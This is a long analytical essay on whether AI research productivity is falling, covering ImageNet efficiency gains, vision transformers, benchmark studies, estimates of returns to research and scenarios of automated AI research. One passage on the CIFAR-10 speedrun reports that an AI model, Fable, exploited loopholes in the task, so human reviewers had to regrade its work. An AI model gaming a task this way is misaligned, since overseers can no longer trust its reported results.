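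Automated architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the ones that work best, was partly a new method and partly a way of using more computing power. Hernandez and Brown found that EfficientNet, which was designed with such a search, was 1.8 times as efficient to train to AlexNet's accuracy as the best hand-designed network. But they counted only the final training run, not the computing used in the search. EfficientNet also kept the skip connections that ResNet had introduced in 2015. Architecture search looks like a late product of the 2012 breakthrough, with computers doing some of the trial and error.

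Vision transformers are the strongest candidate for a second reset. Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped most of these assumptions. They cut each picture into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. When they trained only on ImageNet, their networks scored a few points below ResNets of similar size. When they added 300 million images from outside ImageNet, their best network scored 88.55 percent, compared with 87.54 percent for the best comparable ResNet, and used about a quarter of the computing power.

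Vision transformers barely raised the record at first. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the previous best as 88.5 percent, so the gain was 0.05 percentage points, whereas AlexNet had beaten its nearest rival by almost ten. (Their figure also suggests that OpenCodePapers dates its 90.2 percent result too early, at March 2020, so the burst of progress it shows that winter may not have happened.) The efficiency gain was larger. In a controlled comparison, vision transformers needed between a quarter and half the computing power of ResNets for equal performance. That is one or two doublings of efficiency, or between nine months and three years of progress at the rates above.

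Even this advantage may have come from comparing transformers with an old convolutional network. Smith and colleagues point out that many papers used the original ResNet as their baseline. Their own NFNet reached 90.3 percent with 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips, and they estimate that a vision transformer would need 120,000 on the same chips to reach 90.2 percent. The comparison slightly favours NFNets, which ran less well on other hardware. Still, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that a different modernised convolutional network matched or beat transformers of similar size.

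Transformers contributed something new to image classification, but they were at most a small reset for research productivity there. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined their attention mechanism with convolution, matched the best pure vision transformer of the time with a third less computing power, and set an ImageNet accuracy record of 90.88 percent. Transformers also let researchers use similar components for images and text, a benefit that ImageNet doesn't measure.

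The transformer seems to have been a much bigger advance in language processing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 that they could explain. They extrapolated this figure from small experiments, but it suggests that one invention can renew the supply of ideas in one field and do little in another.

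### When did the easy ideas run low?

Most of the 44-fold efficiency gain came from ideas that were public by the end of 2015. Hernandez and Brown credit GoogLeNet's gain mainly to sparsity (leaving out connections that contribute little). They credit the further gains up to ShuffleNet v2 to more sparsity, batch normalisation and ResNet's skip connections. Batch normalisation alone, introduced in 2015, cut the arithmetic needed to match a GoogLeNet-type network by a factor of 14. Together these ideas account for a 25-fold gain, or 85 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and architecture search accounts for most of the rest.

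This attribution is approximate, because Hernandez and Brown relied partly on the inventors' own accounts, and ShuffleNet's way of leaving out connections was new in 2017 even if the principle was not. But it would explain why gains in accuracy and efficiency slowed at different times. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* describes some AI research as alternating between two stages, in which researchers first reach a new capability using a lot of computation and then reduce the computation it needs. On ImageNet, the first stage slowed in 2016, while the second was still progressing quickly in 2019.

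It is harder to say when improvements that take little compute to run became scarce, because OpenAI last updated its list in June 2020. The best later evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small images on which enthusiasts compete to train a network to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible. Jordan (2024) reports that the best time on one standard graphics processor fell from about 10.4 seconds in 2019 to 6.3 in 2023 and 3.29 in 2024 (*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*). People later reduced it to 1.98 seconds, and in 2026 Anthropic's AI model Fable reached 1.83, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Human reviewers had to regrade Fable's work because the model had also exploited loopholes in the task.

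Training speed doubled about every three years over the whole period, roughly half the pace of the AlexNet series. From 2019 to 2023, it grew at a rate that would double it every five or six years, slow enough to meet Hernandez and Brown's test for a slowdown. Training time then fell by more than two-thirds in about three years. This recovery would be surprising if easy ideas had run out by 2019. A simpler explanation for the slow years is that few people were trying, since the main public competition for training speed had ended in 2020.

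That competition, Stanford DAWN's DAWNBench, also shows how quickly the easiest improvements can run out after a new target is set. In October 2017, its organisers spent $1,113 training a network to 93 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Within a year, a Google team had done it for $12.60, an 88-fold reduction. Over the next 18 months, the cost fell only to $7.43. Cheaper cloud computing and better chips account for part of the early drop, and the first entry ran on old hardware, so the savings did not come from new ideas alone.

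The 2016 date applies only to image classification. Ott and colleagues found that progress in image classification sped up sharply in 2013, followed by notable advances in 3D vision from 2016 and in image generation from 2017. Some of the slowdown on ImageNet may therefore have occurred because researchers moved to problems where easy ideas were still plentiful.

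## How much did output per researcher fall across machine learning benchmarks?

Research productivity on machine learning benchmarks fell by 4 to 26 percent a year, depending on the subfield and the statistical model, according to Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* At those rates, productivity halves in anywhere from a little over two years to 17 years. Besiroglu covered 93 benchmarks, so the estimate doesn't depend on the peculiarities of ImageNet. It is good evidence that output per researcher fell, but how fast it fell is much less certain, mainly because that depends on who counts as a researcher.

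### Ninety-three benchmarks and a count of authors

Of the 93 benchmarks, 56 test computer vision. Most of the others test language processing, and a smaller group tests machine learning on graphs, which are data about items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Besiroglu measured research input by counting the distinct authors publishing in each subfield, using names from Web of Science, a database of journal and conference papers, and arXiv, a public archive where researchers usually post papers before peer review. Besiroglu then fitted an idea production function to the scores and author counts. The results here come from Besiroglu's own summary of November 2020 and from economist Matt Clancy's review of innovation research, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

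The fall in output per researcher is visible without a model. Research input in computer vision rose about tenfold, yet Clancy sees no sign that progress sped up. The same holds for language processing and graphs. If ten times as many people make the same yearly progress, each contributes a tenth as much on average.

The study measures progress on 93 benchmarks but has only a few data series on research effort, because all 56 vision benchmarks share a single count of vision researchers. Using many benchmarks protects against the faults of any one test, such as ImageNet's wrong labels, but an error in the count of vision researchers would distort every vision estimate in the same direction.

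### Yearly rates and half-lives

The figures of 4 and 26 percent must be yearly rates, because the raw data imply a much larger total fall. The number of authors grew tenfold while the pace of progress stayed the same, which implies that output per researcher fell by 90 percent in total. That equals 25 percent a year over eight years or 17 percent a year over twelve, both within Besiroglu's range.

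Modest differences in the yearly rate add up quickly:

| Yearly fall in productivity | Half-life | Share left after eight years | Yearly growth in researchers needed for steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 years | 72% | 4% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 43% | 11% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 17% | 25% |
| 26% | 2.3 years | 9% | 35% |

Over the roughly eight years between AlexNet and the end of Besiroglu's data, the slow rate of decline would have left a researcher in 2020 achieving nearly three-quarters as much as one in 2012. At the fast rate, it would have taken eleven researchers in 2020 to match one in 2012. The slow rate is close to the one Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy as a whole, where research productivity halves every 13 years, according to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022).

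A fall of only 4 percent a year is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in authors. Over eight years, ten times as many vision researchers would have made progress about seven times as fast, and people would have noticed such a large speedup. Perhaps the low figures come from models that discount the extra researchers for duplicated work before dividing progress by effort. If λ is 0.2, for example, a tenfold rise in authors counts as only a 1.6-fold rise in effective research, and steady progress then implies a yearly fall of about 6 percent. The upper part of the range fits the raw data on output per actual person much better.

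### Crowding or a shortage of ideas?

Besiroglu also concluded that researchers lost more by duplicating each other's work ("stepping on toes") than they gained from earlier discoveries ("standing on shoulders"). Losses from duplication should ease if the field stops growing, whereas losses from using up ideas would remain.

Some teams duplicated each other's work. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, an argument for publishing failed experiments, that two teams developed the networks GoogLeNet and VGG independently and at the same time. Failed experiments probably cause more waste than successful ones, because researchers rarely publish them and others then spend time and computing power trying the same things.

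In the idea production function, when progress is steady, crowding accounts for a share 1 − λ of the fall in output per researcher, and depletion accounts for the remaining λ. If λ is 0.3, crowding would explain 70 percent of the fall.

λ is very hard to estimate. If technology and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, many combinations of λ and β fit equally well, and the data determine only the ratio between them. Erdil and colleagues, including Besiroglu, later found that productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely in 67 years of American data that the series held only about as much information on their separate effects as three unrelated years would.

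A poor count of researchers can also be mistaken for crowding. If half of the new authors work on problems unrelated to the benchmarks, the count rises without faster progress, and the result in the equation is the same as if researchers were getting in each other's way. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research input should at least predict progress better than a model in which research input makes no difference. The measure for the American economy did not meet that standard at the usual level of statistical significance. The same doubt applies to machine learning when the number of authors rises tenfold and the pace of progress doesn't change. The claim that crowding outweighed the benefits of building on earlier work is therefore much weaker than the claim that output per author fell.

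Individual research projects provide some separate evidence that adding talent brings diminishing returns. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, analysed 136 vision experiments on ImageNet and on COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in pictures. They rated each team, rather than counting its members, using a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference. A team with twice the rating made an improvement only 21 to 23 percent larger. As they acknowledge, the rating has no natural unit, so it is hard to know what "twice" means in practice. The result also concerns strengthening one team, whereas λ describes adding more teams to a crowded field.

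### Were scores simply too close to perfect?

Besiroglu recalculated progress as if researchers did not slow down near perfect scores, to check whether the ceiling on benchmark scores could explain the fall. In most of the estimates, productivity still fell by at least 10 percent a year.

If ceilings had caused the entire fall, this correction should have brought the rates close to zero, but it did not. Even a 10 percent yearly fall leaves less than half of the original productivity after eight years. Ceilings may have made the decline look steeper on some benchmarks, but if the correction is about the right size, they cannot be the main cause.

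Its size depends on an assumption about how much harder each point becomes near the top. Besiroglu and colleagues spelled out one such assumption in their 2022 study, where they treated a program's accuracy as

accuracy = A ÷ (1 + A)

Here A, the level of the technology, is the number of right answers per wrong answer, so its growth is the gain in log-odds. Going from 80 to 90 percent accuracy counts as 0.81 and going from 98 to 99 percent counts as 0.70, so one point near the top counts almost as much as ten points lower down. On this scale, progress in the ImageNet contest kept its pace until 2015.

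A correction of this kind is inaccurate if the ceiling, the best possible score, is below 100 percent, as it is when many test items have wrong labels. Suppose the ceiling is 96 percent. The step from 90 to 95 percent should then count as more than four times the step from 80 to 85, but a correction that assumes a ceiling of 100 counts it as only about twice as much. Assuming too high a ceiling therefore undervalues later progress, which could explain part of the decline that remained after Besiroglu's correction.

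Random noise has the opposite effect, because counting lucky results as progress makes late research look more productive than it was. Karl and colleagues cite a review of contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions, in which several winners beat their rivals by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

### Who counts as a researcher?

The ceiling test also doesn't change the count of researchers, which is the source of most of the uncertainty. Nobody keeps a list of the people trying to improve a given benchmark, so a count can be narrow, with only specialists, or broad enough to include people in neighbouring areas. Narrow counts grow faster in a young field, so the choice of count can determine how much output per researcher appears to have fallen.

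Published figures for AI research show how far apart the counts can be. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), who find that AI has progressed at roughly constant rates for a long time, report that patents and publications double every ten years. Karl and colleagues cite another estimate in which the number of AI papers appearing each month doubles about every 23 months. For their own work on vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers the OpenAlex database had filed under both computer vision and deep learning. They found that efficiency grew 1.45 times as fast as this group. Since efficiency doubled every nine months, the number of authors must have doubled about every 13 months. (Their figure of 1.45 is a rough estimate of r, and a high r is compatible with a steep fall in productivity.)

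| Count | Time to double | Yearly fall in productivity if progress is steady |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents and publications | 10 years | 7% |
| Computer vision authors, if the tenfold rise took ten years | 3 years | 21% |
| AI papers per month | 23 months | 30% |
| Authors on both computer vision and deep learning | 13 months | 47% |

The counts cover different periods, and two track publications instead of people, so the rows are only roughly comparable. With the same assumed rate of progress in every row, the implied fall ranges from 7 to 47 percent a year, a wider range than Besiroglu's 4 to 26 percent.

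The narrowest count is misleading for the years around 2012 because it leaves out people using older methods. They were trying to raise the same scores, so they belong in the count from the start. The narrowest count doubled every 13 months, growing nearly 600-fold in a decade, and much of that growth must be relabelling. A vision researcher who switched from hand-designed features to neural networks in 2014 would appear as a new author, although nobody had joined the field. The broadest count includes too much, since a great deal of AI research has no connection to these benchmarks. Besiroglu's choice, all authors in a subfield, seems the most sensible of the four. It implies that output per researcher in computer vision fell by roughly 17 to 25 percent a year, without adjusting for what those authors were working on.

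Counting researchers by subfield still misses contributions from outside the subfield. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, the skip connections that ResNet made popular. Transformers use them to process language, but the idea owes a lot to computer vision. The language count therefore leaves out people whose work helped language researchers. Adding every vision author would overcorrect, since most vision papers have no bearing on language. Ho and Whitfill see no clear way to fix the problem.

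Researchers also tend to choose fields that look promising. After AlexNet, people entered computer vision because it was advancing quickly. If many people join a field just after its largest gains, output per researcher falls even when the newcomers do nothing to cause it. Erdil and colleagues note in their study of chess programs that this problem could bias an estimate in either direction.

### Authors with other aims

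Many authors in these counts were not trying to set records. Karl and colleagues mention work on theory, surveys and new benchmarks. Other researchers develop methods that need less computing power, are easier to interpret or are more reliable on unfamiliar data, which need not raise a score. If such work became more common after 2012, the number of authors grew faster than the effort to raise benchmark scores, and the estimates exaggerate the fall in productivity.

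Clancy considers the same objection for corn, where many researchers now work on pest resistance or drought tolerance instead of higher yields. Research effort on corn has risen 6-fold to 20-fold, so productivity would have stayed constant only if the share aimed at yields had dropped by 83 to 95 percent, which Clancy doubts. In computer vision, the share of authors pursuing better scores would need to have dropped by 90 percent, for instance from one in two to one in twenty. That is hard to believe because, as Karl and colleagues complain, a new method in the field has little chance of publication unless it beats the best existing score. A smaller shift is quite plausible. If the share had halved, a tenfold rise in authors would amount to a fivefold rise in relevant effort, and productivity would have fallen by 15 percent a year over ten years instead of 21.

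Larger teams may also inflate the count of researchers. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* reports that the average number of authors per AI paper rose between 1983 and 2023. If papers now name more people who contributed only a little, the number of authors grows faster than the amount of research. But if modern projects need more people, the extra authors belong in the count.

Inexperience is a less convincing explanation. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) counts 157,856 people who posted AI papers on arXiv between 1993 and 2019, and 99 percent of them had posted none before 2000. These newer authors always produced fewer papers each than the older ones, but their output rose slightly from 2013 to 2019, while progress per author was supposedly falling. The average paper must therefore have contributed less to benchmark scores.

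### The missing computing power

The estimates leave out computing power, so they probably understate the fall in output per researcher. Researchers had far more computing power for each experiment after 2012, and it produced some of the progress that the estimates credit to people. Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the computing power of milestone AI models doubled about every six months in the deep learning era, and that computing power accounts for 71 percent of the variation in performance on ImageNet.

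Their 2022 results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Across the two vision benchmarks, 1 percent more computing power went with 0.145 to 0.176 percent faster progress. If computing power quadrupled every year, as it did for milestone models, this alone should have sped up progress by 22 to 28 percent annually. Since vision research didn't visibly speed up, each author's ideas must have been contributing even less than the headcount suggests. The true effect is probably smaller, because most projects did not grow as fast as the milestone models, but it could easily cancel out the exaggeration from counting authors with other aims.

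Bloom and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their studies of other fields because they base their input figures on research spending, which includes equipment as well as salaries. No comparable spending record exists for the thousands of university groups and companies that worked on these benchmarks.

### Ageing benchmarks and an early end date

Besiroglu's data end around 2019 or 2020, when language researchers had been using transformers for only about three years and vision transformers were just appearing. The estimates are averages over the first seven or eight years after AlexNet, so they do not show whether productivity fell steadily or dropped sharply and then levelled off. The count of ImageNet contest entries, though a crude measure, suggests a sharp early drop.

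The set of benchmarks is also fixed, and gains tend to come easily when a test is new, as in DAWNBench's first year. If researchers kept moving to new problems and made quick early progress on each one, their productivity would appear to fall on every benchmark they left behind. Besiroglu's rates are therefore a better guide to how quickly established problems became harder than to how quickly the whole field did.

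## Can a steep decline and high returns both be true?

Yes, because research productivity and the returns to research effort, r, measure different things. Research productivity is the pace of progress divided by the number of researchers, while r is the pace of progress divided by the growth rate of that number. A field that recruits quickly can therefore have sharply falling productivity and a high r, and computer vision after 2012 seems to have had both. On a narrow count of researchers, productivity fell by almost half every year, yet each doubling of researchers came with about one and a half doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Most estimates for language models put r between 1 and 2, but they are too uncertain to show whether r has changed since the vision era.

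### One set of numbers, two results

Erdil and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency in computer vision by the growth rate in the number of authors, which gives a simple ratio of 1.45 for 2012 to 2022. The ratio uses the nine-month doubling time for efficiency and their narrow count of authors, those working on both computer vision and deep learning.

The fall in productivity follows from the same trends. Growth rates are easiest to compare in log points, where a rate of 1 a year means multiplying by about 2.7 every year. Doubling every nine months is a rate of ln 2 ÷ 0.75, or 0.92 a year, so:

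growth in authors = 0.92 ÷ 1.45 = 0.64 a year

The number of authors therefore rose by nearly 90 percent a year. If efficiency kept growing at a steady rate of 0.92 a year, research productivity fell by 47 percent a year, halving every 13 months. By 2022 an author contributed about one six-hundredth as much percentage growth as an author in 2012, even though efficiency rose about 10,000-fold over the decade.

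When progress is steady, productivity falls as fast as the number of researchers rises, whatever the value of r. If the number of authors had grown by only 10 percent a year and r had still been 1.45, efficiency growth would eventually have settled at about 15 percent a year, a small fraction of its actual pace. Yet productivity would have declined more slowly than it did, by only 9 percent a year.

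Erdil and colleagues made the same calculation for three other kinds of software. Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error, here by playing Atari games. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming solvers find the best plan within fixed limits. The last three columns below follow from the doubling times and ratios, assuming steady progress.

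| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Yearly growth in authors | Yearly fall in productivity | Extra authors per doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 89% | 47% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 58% | 37% | 52% |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 8% | 7% | 58% |

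In both computer vision and linear programming, a doubling of efficiency went with about 60 percent more authors. But efficiency doubled every nine months in vision and only every six years in linear programming, so research productivity fell by 47 percent a year in vision and 7 percent a year in linear programming. The steep fall in vision mostly reflects how fast people joined the field, and does not show that ideas ran out unusually quickly for the progress made.

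The figure for SAT solvers is much rougher than the others. It combines a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as faster hardware with the usual assumption that hardware performance doubles every two years.

### Should steady absolute gains count as constant productivity?

Comparing a percentage gain in technology with an absolute number of researchers may seem unfair, because measured productivity is bound to fall if technology and the number of researchers both grow exponentially. On this objection, a researcher who adds the same absolute amount every year should count as equally productive throughout.

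By that standard, productivity in computer vision rose. If AlexNet's efficiency is set to 1 and efficiency doubled every nine months, it grew by about 1.5 units in the first year and by about 6,200 in the tenth. The number of authors rose about 310-fold over the nine years between, so the absolute gain per author rose about 13-fold. On a steady path, absolute gains per researcher rise when r is above 1, stay constant when it equals 1 and fall when it is below 1, so an estimate of r is enough to tell whether productivity rose by this standard.

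Absolute gains make a poor definition of productivity because they depend on which quantity is used to measure the technology. The same progress in vision can be measured as a fall in the computing power needed to match AlexNet. Researchers saved about 60 percent of AlexNet's original total in the first year and about 0.015 percent of it in the tenth. Measured this way, the absolute gain per author fell more than a millionfold. The proportional rate of progress is 0.92 log points a year by either measure.

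Discoveries also tend to improve efficiency proportionally. A method that removes half of a program's arithmetic doubles its efficiency, however efficient the program already was. Some methods help more at larger scales, but proportional improvement is still a better starting assumption than a fixed gain from each discovery.

The objection is right that it would be strange to expect constant productivity. If each author in 2022 had contributed as much percentage growth as an author in 2012, the efficiency of vision programs would have been doubling about twice a day. Some decline was inevitable once hundreds of times as many people were working on the same problems. The useful question is how much progress the extra people brought, which r measures.

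### How reliable is the estimate for vision?

Erdil and colleagues estimated r with a Bayesian method as well as the simple ratio. The method starts from a prior (a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data) and narrows it using observations. Their prior was deliberately loose, with a 90 percent range for r from about 0.03 to 37.5. Data on the growth in efficiency and in the number of authors narrowed that range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44.

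That is a lot to learn from a single observation of progress. Much of the narrowing comes from the prior, which treats steady exponential growth in both the number of authors and efficiency as the typical case. In that case r equals the simple ratio, so a median of 1.44 provides little independent support for a ratio of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of prior, and Epoch AI adds that nobody can test the model's fit with only one data point.

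The calculation is even less informative about why productivity fell. The median for λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers at a given moment, is 1.41. Taken literally, that means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, the opposite of the crowding that Besiroglu reported in 2020. But the 90 percent range for λ is 0.29 to 6.02, wide enough to include severe crowding. For β, the drag from ideas getting harder to find, the range is 0.22 to 4.05.

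Even the range for r is probably too narrow, because it treats the nine-month doubling time for efficiency as exact. On a steady path, r is the doubling time of authors divided by the doubling time of efficiency, here 13 months divided by nine. If authors still double every 13 months, the 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months for efficiency puts r between 0.5 and 3.3. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for efficiency gives 0.8.

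The choice of which authors to count matters just as much. The total number of authors in computer vision, which Besiroglu used, doubled about every three years. If efficiency doubled every nine months, r would be 4 and productivity would have fallen by 21 percent a year. A broader count thus gives both a gentler decline and higher returns, while the steepest published declines, which use narrow counts, come with some of the lowest values of r.

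The estimate also relies on a single average rate for the whole decade. A field with high returns until 2016 and low returns afterwards could start and end at the same levels as one with constant returns.

### A small reset in computer chess

The data for chess are far better. Stockfish is a free chess program that its developers update frequently, and records of its progress cover 255 dates between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues converted each gain in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, into a gain in efficiency. They used Stockfish's own tests of how much stronger it plays when it runs faster. Doubling its speed adds about 99 Elo points.

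The chess estimate uses the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers try out proposed changes to Stockfish, as its measure of research input. A major Stockfish contributor had recommended this measure. Because it counts experiments instead of people, the chess result describes the returns to testing ideas, and more computers can raise the input even if no one new joins.

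Efficiency grew about 55 percent a year and testing about 23 percent, a simple ratio of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to the full series and found an r of only 0.83 (standard error 0.15), so the simple ratio was almost three times too high.

The ratio equals r only once the pace of progress has settled. The fitted λ was 0.39, so progress responded weakly to extra testing. In the equation, the gap between the current pace and the sustainable pace closes at a rate of roughly λ times the growth of research input. Here that is 0.39 × 0.23, or 0.09 a year, so the gap takes nearly eight years to halve. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of about 19 percent a year. Stockfish's efficiency grew by an average of 55 percent a year, so even eleven years of data mostly covered a period of unusually fast gains.

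Some of those gains arrived almost at once. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network to judge board positions, which hand-written rules had done before, and efficiency jumped. This looks like a smaller version of the 2012 reset, in that a different way of doing a central task suddenly improved a program that people had been refining for years.

In the fitted equation, the jump is a lucky draw, and λ and β are the same before and after it. Erdil and colleagues allowed for occasional large jumps, but histories simulated from their model rarely contained one as big as that of 2020. They did not estimate r separately for the years before and after the jump, so the case does not show whether the neural network gave the developers a richer supply of ideas. It does show that a simple ratio can be badly misleading when the record includes such a jump.

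The chess data also offer some evidence that research input has any effect on progress, which Erdil and colleagues could not establish for the American economy. They fitted two versions of the model to the first 80 percent of the data, one in which testing affects progress and one in which it does not. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version with an effect. Erdil and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on which version happened to allow for larger jumps.

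The ratio for vision is probably less misleading than the one for chess, because the number of vision authors grew nearly three times as fast as Stockfish testing. If λ were 1, the gap between the actual and sustainable pace in vision would have halved about every 13 months, and the effect of the initial burst would have faded well before 2022. If λ were as low as in chess, each halving would have taken almost three years, and the ten-year average would still overstate r noticeably. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the others because the chess data are the best.

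### The same calculation for language models

Most interest in r now concerns what would happen if AI research were automated. If AI programs did all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers, better software would act like a larger research staff. Progress would then speed up if r were above 1 and gradually fade if it were below 1. When people do the research and their numbers keep growing, crossing 1 has no such dramatic effect.

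*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 a year at leading AI companies to get 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The staff figure averages two estimates for the period since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and means that headcount multiplied by about 2.4 every year.

The efficiency figure is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running freely available language models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware (1.17 a year). The other half is divided equally among the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level (0.99), the part of training progress that does not depend on scale (0.09), and the old ImageNet estimate (0.92). Removing the ImageNet estimate leaves the average at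 0.92, so including it does not affect the comparison with vision.

By coincidence, that average equals the rate for vision. The estimates of 1.45 and 1.07 therefore differ only because research input grew at 0.64 a year in the first calculation and 0.86 in the second. Faster hiring also implies a steeper fall in productivity. If progress was steady, output per employee at these companies fell by about 58 percent a year, halving roughly every ten months.

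A simpler calculation gives nearly the same r. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that efficiency and research input both triple every year, which makes r exactly 1. They describe this as a very rough calibration, and the estimates they collect vary widely. Efficiency may triple each year, or grow tenfold counting improvements made after a model's main training, while staff at the leading companies doubles or triples. Tenfold efficiency growth and a doubling of staff would give an r of 3.3.

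Again, a broader count gives a very different answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23 percent a year. Dividing by that figure gives an r of about 4.4 and a fall in productivity of 19 percent a year. Leading companies hire many people from the rest of the sector, so growth in their headcount overstates growth in the total supply of researchers. But the sector total includes many people whose work has little effect on the most advanced models.

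### How rising computing power can inflate r

Counts of authors or staff leave out computing power, which has grown even faster. They therefore understate the growth in research input, which makes r too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative in which computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending and staff for one-third. Research input then grows at 1.15 a year, and r falls to 0.80.

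Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat computing power for experiments as the only research input, partly to keep their equations simple. They acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute. They estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If computing power for experiments grew 4.5-fold a year, as it did for the largest training runs, r would be about 0.83. This matches the chess estimate, which also uses experiments as its input, but that could easily be chance.

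Computing power can also affect the numerator, measured progress in algorithms. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that some methods, such as the transformer, save much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. If computing power had stayed at its 2012 level, researchers might have invented the same methods but gained little from them. If so, part of the measured progress depended on larger computers, and an r estimated from those years would be too high for a period when computing power grew slowly.

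The correction could be very large. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6. If we count only the other changes, efficiency grew at 0.09 a year, and r would be about 0.1.

An r of 0.1 almost certainly understates what researchers could do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. With less computing power, they would have had more reason to look for savings that work on small machines. We cannot tell from the evidence how many such savings they would have found, so the correction could be anywhere between none and nearly all of the measured progress.

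Other errors could make r too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also warn that author counts could bias r in either direction. If neighbouring fields that contributed ideas grew more slowly than the number of authors counted, r is too low.

### Has r changed since the vision era?

The published estimates overlap too much to answer this question. The table adds two estimates for vision and one for language models, all of which appear in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The uncertainty ranges use different levels, mostly 90 or 95 percent.

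| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
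| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | 1.0 | none given |

Even the direction of any change in r depends on the source. Ho and Whitfill counted published authors in each field, and their central estimate rises from 1.26 for vision to 1.89 for language models. Comparing Erdil and colleagues' 1.44 for vision with the two estimates that use company staff instead suggests that r has fallen. Ho and Whitfill's comparison is fairer because both figures use the same method, but the ranges for those figures overlap from 1.07 to 2.09.

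The company estimates are also harder to compare with the vision estimates because the periods differ. The staff figures begin in late 2022. The main efficiency figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only April 2024 to November 2025, while the other three go back to 2012. One of these efficiency figures tracks the cost of running a finished model, and the others track the cost of training one. These mismatches could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 1.44 and 1.07.

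All the vision estimates of r use data from after the switch to deep networks, so none covers image recognition before AlexNet. They suggest that adding researchers brought large gains in efficiency under the new methods, but they don't show whether returns were lower with hand-designed features, before the 2012 reset.

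## Which studies find no steep decline?

Two studies seem to contradict the evidence of a steep fall, mostly because they measure something different from the studies that found one. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, fit five decades of AI progress with a model in which productivity has no downward trend. If one instead divides growth by research input, as Bloom and colleagues do, a constant-productivity model that matches Douglas and Verstyuk's benchmark index implies a fall of more than 20 percent a year. Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2020 dissertation put the fall at 4 to 26 percent a year, later found with two colleagues that vision experiments using the same resources produced slightly larger gains over time.

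### An index of 8,858 benchmarks

Scores on a single benchmark eventually reach a maximum. To avoid this limit, Douglas and Verstyuk combined scores for 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset into one index, much as a stock market index combines share prices. The scores come from Papers With Code, a public database of benchmark results.

The benchmark index grows each day by the average percentage improvement on the records broken that day, multiplied by the number of records broken and divided by the number of benchmarks added over the previous year. The average gives more weight to benchmarks with many entries. The index has doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, or grown 26 to 32 percent a year, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years.

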